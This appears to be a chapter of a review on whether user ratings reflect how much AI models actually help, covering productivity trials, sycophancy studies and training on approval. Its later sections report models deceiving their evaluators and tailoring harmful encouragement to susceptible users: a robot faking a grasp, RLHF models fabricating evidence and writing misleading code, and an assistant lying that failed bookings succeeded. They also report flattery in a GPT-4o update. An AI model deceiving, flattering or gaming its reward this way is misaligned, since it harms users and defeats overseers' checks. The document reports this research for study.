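The assistant's past accuracy mattered only when students received feedback. Without it, the consistently wrong assistant was at least as persuasive as the consistently right one (48 versus 38 percent, a difference that could easily be chance). But after feedback had shown the helpful assistant to be right four times, students often followed it when it was wrong for the first time.

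The conversations convinced 42 percent of students overall, compared with 17 percent for the hints. Both formats supported the same wrong answers, so these figures directly measure persuasion without correctness. Students also found the conversational assistants more persuasive and more likeable.

Participants' ratings also depended on feedback. In the first experiment, where they learned the correct answers, they rated their willingness to rely on the helpful assistant at 4.1 out of 7 and on the unhelpful one at 2.5. In the second, without feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Participants noticed that the unhelpful assistant made more errors, but they thought it was wrong about as often as an assistant that had been right half the time.

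People resisted false arguments better when they already knew something about the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled suitable rounds from all four experiments and estimated that a true answer was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one when participants were 90 percent sure of their original view. When participants were 50 percent sure, the advantage was about 1 point.

In the fourth experiment, language models persuaded people in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 65 percent for human advisers. The models' messages were about four times as long, but presentation alone can't explain the models' advantage, because they were also more accurate. When arguing for a correct answer, the models made false statements in about 5 percent of conversations, compared with 35 percent for the humans.

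Flattery may have helped too. When an assistant flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after controlling for several features of the participant's opening message. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so assistants may have flattered people who already seemed receptive.

The evidence on length is more direct. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the explanations to the model's own level of certainty helped people judge which answers were right. They measured confidence in an answer rather than satisfaction with an assistant, but the finding suggests one reason long answers do well in arenas.

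Misplaced confidence can also prevent users from fixing a problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied novices working on technical problems. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, sycophantic help could keep the novices from correcting their misconceptions.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared sycophancy with different things, so their results on whether people like it appear to conflict. The last column below shows each difference divided by the full range of its scale, which makes 5-point and 7-point ratings easier to compare.

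| Study | Comparison | Rating | Difference | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Baseline against objective | Satisfaction | +0.64 | +16% |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Supportive against critical | Response quality | +0.46 | +8% |
| Naveed and Fain | Hard-sycophantic against baseline | Satisfaction | −0.12, not significant | −3% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic against ordinary | Usefulness | −0.07 | −2% |

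Cheng and colleagues found that their supportive assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Their experiment therefore compared roughly normal agreement with much less agreement, as Naveed and Fain did when they compared the baseline with the objective persona. People preferred the normal amount in both studies. In the last two rows, the model already agreed with users often, and ratings didn't rise when it agreed more.

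Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have made their assistants about as validating as users want. If so, researchers who only test a more flattering version of an ordinary assistant could wrongly conclude that agreement doesn't affect ratings. Testing a less agreeable version as well would show whether sycophancy already raises the ordinary assistant's ratings.

The strength of the instructions matters for the same reason. Rathje and colleagues found that strongly sycophantic chatbots changed political attitudes, but according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, the standard models in those experiments had no effect. We can't infer how much an ordinary chatbot changes people's views from the results of one instructed to validate everything.

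Flattery and agreement may also have different effects. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Sun and Wang (2026) of attitudes towards self-driving vehicles, in which agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI. If flattery puts people off, an experiment that adds both at once could fail to detect the effect of agreement.

People also have more at stake in some tasks than others. Someone describing a fight with a friend may want to hear that she behaved well, but few people need reassurance about a company's earnings forecast. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could be more harmful when a decision touches on people's identity or self-image. They also cite evidence in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias in a classic puzzle about finding a hidden rule. People solve that puzzle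 by looking for cases that would prove their guess wrong, so an assistant that supports the guess is little help.

The studies that report harm and those that report benefits also used different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their assistants with no assistant, so a slanted one could still improve decisions by supplying useful facts. Cheng and colleagues compared two assistants that gave opposite verdicts. A sycophantic assistant could be better than none and still be worse than a frank one.

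## Do people know how much an assistant helped them?

A user's rating records how good the help seemed. How much the help achieved depends on a comparison:

benefit = outcome with the assistant − outcome without it

Someone who has just used an assistant may know how the task went, but she has to imagine how it would have gone without the assistant. A few studies asked people to estimate the benefit and also measured it. The clearest of these is a trial with software developers.

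### A coin flip for each task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trial used data from February to June 2025. METR paid $150 an hour to the 16 participants, programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years.

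Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Developers had to define the tasks before the coin flip because AI can otherwise inflate output, for example by leading people to split one job into several.

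The developers completed 246 tasks. The effect of AI on the time they took is

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The last column below applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
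| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown was 2 to 39 percent more time. The slowdown may therefore have been small, but the developers believed they had saved a fifth of their time.

The developers were reasonable judges of their work in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for this, which reduced the difference in average times from 34 percent to 19 percent.

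The developers also reported their own task times, and many recorded their screens. If their confidence in AI had biased these records, it would probably have made work with AI look faster. So they had good information about each task but still got the direction of the overall effect wrong.

One likely reason is that nobody did the same task twice. Each developer finished about 15 tasks, which took from minutes to hours. On a two-hour task, a 19 percent slowdown adds about 23 minutes, which is easy to miss when tasks differ so much.

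When they used AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for speed. Their optimism may also have caused part of the slowdown, since anyone who realised that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code very well. Becker and colleagues said that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

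### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Later measurements suggest that AI sped developers up. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

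Both intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because some tasks and developers are missing from it. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. More developers than before declined to take part at all, and one participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

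In a product's ratings, the task channel makes an assistant look better, because users stop bringing it the jobs it does badly. It made AI look less helpful in METR's trial, because developers withheld the jobs on which they expected AI to help most. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the measured one. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

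Two other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran an AI agent on one task while working on another also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

A developer who turns down paid work to avoid giving up AI loses income, so her refusal is better evidence that she values AI than a free star rating would be, but it doesn't prove that AI makes her faster. In the first trial, many developers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average.

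### Speed and value in surveys

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

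For comparison, taking 18 percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.18)). The survey covered different people and somewhat newer tools, and the trial probably underestimated the gain, so we can't treat the whole gap between 1.2 and 3 as exaggeration.

The difference between speed and value explains some of it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. All ten take her 20 hours with AI and would have taken 38 by hand, so she might truthfully report that AI made her 1.9 times as fast.

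But without AI she might never have done the tenth task. If it is worth no more than each of the others, she did ten tasks in 20 hours with AI instead of nine in 18 without it, which is no gain in value per hour. If it is worth as much as ten of the others, the value of her work per hour was 1.9 times as high with AI. If she withheld the tenth task from a trial, the trial would show no benefit in either case.

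METR had tentative doubts about the value estimates too, though it didn't consider averages this high implausible. It looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented.

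METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial and may have corrected or overcorrected their estimates because of it. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

Reviews of research on AI coding find a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the gains claimed by users and vendors are the largest, and those measured independently are the smallest. The highest and lowest figures differ by about 70 percentage points. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in how much AI helped, since it seems to help inexperienced developers and new projects more. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure.

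The wording of a survey can also hide harm. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of coding assistants, warns about questions that ask only about improvement. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI makes them faster, people it slows down and people it doesn't affect may both answer "disagree". The review also found that studies often reported gains in speed or output alongside critical opinions of the tools, so users can dislike an assistant that helps them.

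### Staff surveys and activity logs

AI companies use such surveys to judge how much their models speed up in-house research. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

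The Decoder reports that in a larger Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that the model Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. According to company records, Anthropic's developers were producing 8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. Anthropic said the figure of 8 almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, and thought that 4 was somewhat high too.

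Logs therefore don't automatically correct inflated survey answers. They record what people did with AI, but someone still has to estimate what would have happened without it. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR described as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

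The estimate is too high for the same reason as the developer's 1.9 in the example above. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar estimate from code changes in OpenAI's Codex, and notes that some of that code might not have been worth writing without AI.

Logs are more useful for finding changes that people don't notice. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared developers' activity in their code editors with their survey answers. The number of deletions grew more than ten times as much among AI users as among non-users. In the survey, developers clearly reported higher productivity but were more ambivalent about other changes. The extra deletions could reflect wasted work or quick tests of ideas, so they don't show that the developers were wrong about their productivity.

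Another approach is to measure the results of the whole company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined employee surveys with internal data on models, computing power and staffing. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

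METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The doubling doesn't show that employees who estimated a fourfold gain were wrong, because they were judging their own output, and a company's progress also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

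### Practice scores and exam scores

An assistant can improve a student's current work while reducing what she learns. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

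*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* compared students who practised with one of two AI assistants to a control group that had no AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning. According to the abstract on downes.ca, practice scores were 48 percent higher with GPT Base and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the assistants away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had access.

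These percentages are relative to the control group. If the control group averaged 40 out of 100 in practice, the GPT Base group would average about 59. If the control group then averaged 60 on the exam, the GPT Base group would average about 50.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. The mistake is understandable, because they had just solved more problems than they could have solved alone. Their practice scores accurately measured what student and assistant could do together. A student who rated GPT Base after practice would have had no exam result to consider.

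### Medical advice that didn't change decisions

Good advice also has to improve what the user does next. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people without medical training decide whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or look after themselves. In March 2024, 600 people living in Germany each read a real patient's description of symptoms. They chose one of these options, saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and chose again.

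| Source of advice | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

The researchers gave ChatGPT each patient's full description and showed participants its answer, rather than having participants use it themselves. Participants therefore couldn't leave out a symptom the way the woman with the spare room left out her employment status. Any problem must have arisen in ChatGPT's advice or in how people used that advice.

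An assistant may fail to improve people's decisions because it has little to add or because people don't make good use of its advice. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that language models on their own chose the right level of care in 57.8 to 76.0 percent of cases, compared with 47.3 to 62.4 percent for laypeople. These ranges overlap, so some models had little to add. But in separate interviews by Kopka and colleagues, some people said that too much information overwhelmed them. People also tended to accept recommendations that fitted what they already knew, which would make a correction less effective.

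The trial measured people's decisions but not their satisfaction, so we don't know whether they thought ChatGPT had helped. The interviews suggest that their opinions could have depended on things other than how much it helped, since advice that seemed personal or felt like a social interaction increased trust. The models are more than two years old, so conversations with current ones might turn out differently.

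### Novices in a laboratory

Users don't always become more convinced that AI is helping. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and one of the two groups could also use leading language models. Participants worked alone on tasks such as growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

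Only 5.2 percent of the language-model group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The language-model group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance) and got further through most of the procedures. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

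They also asked participants about the models in weeks 2 and 8. By week 8, people with access had become less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without access had become more convinced that the models would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so a difference in how hard they found the work probably doesn't explain these changes. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

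The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. People who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group. The quick start may have impressed novices at first, but less so after several failed experiments. The model users' falling confidence fits the main result better than the internet group's rising confidence does, although if the models gave a modest benefit, some users may have become too pessimistic.

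### What makes self-reports more accurate

Quick feedback probably helped the novices judge how useful the assistant was. They could see cells die, and those who submitted DNA for sequencing got the results within 24 hours. Similarly, in the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, people rated a consistently wrong assistant much lower than a helpful one only when they learned the correct answers.

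The feedback has to concern the right outcome. A student who wants to know whether she is learning needs to take a test without the assistant, and a practice score she earned with its help may make her estimate less accurate. Delay also matters, because a developer may not discover for months that code she wrote quickly is hard to maintain.

To judge how much AI helped, people also need to see what happens without it. The developers in METR's first trial got feedback on every task but had no matching task to compare each one with. They did about 15 tasks each, too few to reliably reveal a 19 percent difference even if they had compared their average times with and without AI. Even with all 246 tasks and a correction for difficulty, the confidence interval almost reached zero. People could judge a larger effect from fewer tasks, so someone who says that AI cut a routine weekly report from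 a day to an hour is probably right that it helped, and roughly by how much.

Expertise helps people find mistakes in an answer, but it doesn't necessarily help them judge how much an assistant improves their work. The developers knew their projects well and still misjudged the assistant's effect, and the economists and machine-learning experts were even further off. Doctors can also follow bad advice in their own field. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. They didn't know that the researchers had included cases in which the model's answer or its citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but some of them relied on it when it was wrong.

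For productivity surveys, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers rather than relying on workers' estimates of their own gains. A manager can compare several people's output over time, which a worker usually can't. But she may not see how many hours they spent correcting the AI's mistakes, so her estimate would be more useful alongside records of their time.

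## What happens when models are trained on their users' approval?

Training an assistant on its users' approval changes how it behaves. The training reinforces whatever raised the ratings, including better help, a warmer tone or a well-hidden failure. A company that only uses approval to compare two assistants may pick the wrong one, but the assistants stay the same.

### The feedback loop

Training on approval usually has four steps:

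1. People rate the assistant's answers, either by choosing between two or by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings.
3. The assistant writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.
4. The company tries the new version on users, whose ratings help it decide whether the assistant has improved. These ratings can also train the next reward model.

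Companies need a reward model because people can't rate enough answers themselves. According to DeepMind (2017), a person had to review only about 0.1 percent of the program's behaviour in an early version of this method.

Suppose users approve 70 percent of answers that open with a compliment and 60 percent of otherwise identical answers that don't. If one answer in ten opens with a compliment, the overall approval rate is 61 percent, so compliments add only 1 point. If training then teaches the assistant to open every answer with a compliment, approval rises to 70 percent. The company sees a 9-point improvement, even though the advice hasn't changed.

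The loop can fail because of the reward model or because of the people it imitates. If the reward model gives high scores to answers that people dislike, the company can find out in step 4. If people misjudge which answers are good, their new ratings will probably repeat the mistake.

### A robot that seemed to grasp

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had non-experts compare pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour. The program learned from these choices to play Atari games and control simulated robots, without access to the tasks' own reward functions. OpenAI reported that this sometimes worked better than training on those reward functions, because people guided the program better than the functions' designers had.

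But one robot, trained to grasp items, learned to fool the people judging it by placing its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The judges had the kind of partial view that Lang and colleagues later analysed. Improving that view was enough here because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what the judges couldn't see.

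### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Mistakes in text can be harder to expose. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model underwent reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

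The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

These judges had not asked the questions and didn't need the answers, so the study isolates the judge's role. They also had little reason to prefer flattering answers, so the results are more likely due to persuasion than to pleasing the judges.

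| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts of judges with no time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

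The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up less accurate than random guessing.

In programming, the approval rate and the judges' error rate rose by almost the same amount. Each extra approval raises the error rate if the program is wrong and lowers it if the program is correct. If the number of correct programs hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

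After training, the model made up more plausible evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but was organised more clearly, so its error was easy to find.

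The programming results are less direct evidence about training on approval, because the reward came from two simple tests rather than from people. Wen and colleagues chose this reward after a pilot study in which judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. But the reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

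Models trained on actual correctness gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

The student judges didn't make less effort after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. More time might still have helped them, and the models were small by 2024 standards. But Wen and colleagues point out that public ratings often come from untrained people who may spend only about a minute on each.

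### Learning which users to mislead

Unlike those judges, a user often tells the assistant about herself before she rates it, so the assistant can learn which people will reward bad advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this by training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without a separate reward model.

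In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

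In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some rated encouragement highly, while others preferred sound advice. Background information suggested that the first group depended too much on the chatbot and were easy to convince, and that the second group were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

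Training on approval would favour an assistant that gives harmful encouragement only to the users who approve of it. Suppose 2 users in 100 approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 2. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can get all 100. To the company, the rise from 98 to 100 looks like a small improvement. If its staff read a random sample of 50 conversations, there is a 36 percent chance that none would involve a susceptible user.

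When Williams and colleagues removed the explicit description of users as gullible, the model still learned to target the susceptible group from other differences in users' background information.

They argue that paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting, since a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn much more about a user who both talks to it and rates its answers. Paid raters who hold the conversations themselves have some of the same exposure.

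Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. These benchmarks contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues then tried two ways to prevent it. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, which did little for the therapy chatbot even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

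All the users in these experiments were simulated, and what they rewarded depended largely on the researchers' instructions. Williams and colleagues accept that some of this feedback was unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly give similar ratings. The experiments show how training on such ratings can change a model, but they don't measure how common such ratings are.

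### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

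The update also included changes to memory and to how the model used recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on thumbs, the combined score is

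(1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

When user approval has a weight of 20 percent, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses at one-third, so a modest change in the weights can abruptly change which answer the training favours.

Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use with those for the old version. Users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

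Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check on this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped train the model. If users rate agreeable answers higher, adding their ratings to the training would encourage agreement, which would then look like an improvement in the trial.

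OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other evidence, after the launch, so feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. People may like a single flattering answer but complain when they notice the same flattery in every conversation. They can also explain the complaint in words, while a thumbs-up combines all their reasons into one click.

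In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice users later regret, but less with errors they never discover.

In its second account, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would also treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials went well. For some launches, volunteers would try the model early and give direct feedback. These changes return some of the judging to OpenAI's staff, after users' approval had outweighed their doubts.

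We can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed, since OpenAI combined several changes in one update. The launch decision offers a stronger lesson, because favourable ratings led OpenAI to release a model it withdrew a few days later.

### How users rated risky conversations

Later evidence from Claude suggests that users may also approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to look for three kinds of risk in conversations on Claude.ai:

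- *Reality distortion* means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. For example, Claude might confirm that strangers are conspiring against her.
- *Value judgment distortion* means that she hands moral judgments over to the assistant, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion* means that she hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it.

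Sharma and colleagues call these risks "disempowerment potential", because a conversation can have them without causing harm. Severe potential was rare in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic found it for reality distortion in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100 and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000.

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so it didn't arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

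When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings fell below average if users seemed to have acted on the assistant's moral judgments or sent messages that didn't reflect their own values. Ratings stayed above average if users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users can regret a message after seeing how the other person reacts, but they have no reason to lower the rating for a false story they still believe.

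The low ratings for harmful actions are partly a result of how the researchers identified the cases. Signs of harmful actions often included expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The high ratings for false beliefs don't have this problem.

The study also doesn't show that the risky behaviour caused the high ratings. Users who seek reassurance may rate most answers highly, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who click the rating buttons may not be typical users. Their ratings also applied to whole conversations rather than to particular answers.

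Sharma and colleagues separately tested whether a reward model would favour answers that disempower the user. They created 360 conversations designed to elicit such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best one from samples of different sizes. A larger sample gives the reward model more answers to choose from, so its scoring has more influence on the result.

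The share of disempowering answers among the highest-scoring ones changed little as the number of sampled answers grew. It would have risen if the reward model had favoured them. The reward model therefore didn't reproduce the preference suggested by users' thumbs ratings, but it didn't discourage the behaviour either. The language model that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

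This matters for current assistants because developers still train on human feedback. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote that this feedback plays "a central role" in the later stages of training. Developers now often add artificial examples generated from written principles, so users' preferences are only one influence on the result.

### Votes combined with explicit checks

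Arena has tried combining votes with a checklist to train models that generate images from text. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) began with a reward model trained on about 5 million votes between pairs of images. When they trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on the reward model's predicted votes alone, the images' predicted score kept rising while their quality levelled off and then declined. The images tended to gain generic decoration and sometimes left out things the user had asked for.

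Ban and colleagues therefore added *rubrics*, lists of explicit criteria. A language model turned each request into an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested object appeared in the right style. Another list checked for unwanted additions, but only when the user seemed to want exactly what the request described, since someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may be happy to see flowers beside it.

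The combined reward was

R = preference + faithfulness + g × constraints

The faithfulness score is for including what the user asked for, and the constraints score is for leaving out unwanted additions. The value of g is 1 for strict requests and 0 for others. The researchers put all three scores on a common scale before adding them.

After a first round of training, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring tricks. The model added garbled text nobody had requested, and it made realistic photographs when people had asked for drawings. For a second round, they added a veto that removed any positive preference score from an image that used either trick against the user's wishes. A score of 1.5 would drop to 0, while a score of −0.5 would stay the same.

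Ban and colleagues used the fault detector only to veto images with these faults, because a model that earned points for passing the detector might learn to exploit it. When they gave points instead of using a veto, the trained model's win rate against the original fell from 63 to 53 percent.

The table shows how often two language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model's images to the original model's. The final version averages the model trained with vetoes and the one trained without them.

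| Training signal | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Votes, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Final version | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The checklist alone did worse than the votes alone, but the combination beat both. The GPT-5.4 figures are probably the better guide, because the researchers used Gemini's judgments to choose which saved version of each model to report. Adding the veto helped because the two models had different weaknesses and averaging them kept some of the strengths of each, but the veto didn't improve the overall win rate by itself.

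People also preferred the result. In blind votes on Arena, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, equivalent to winning about 60 percent of decisive votes against the original. A similar method raised the rating of another image model, Ideogram 4, by about 20 points, but the margins of error were large enough that the true gain could have been small.

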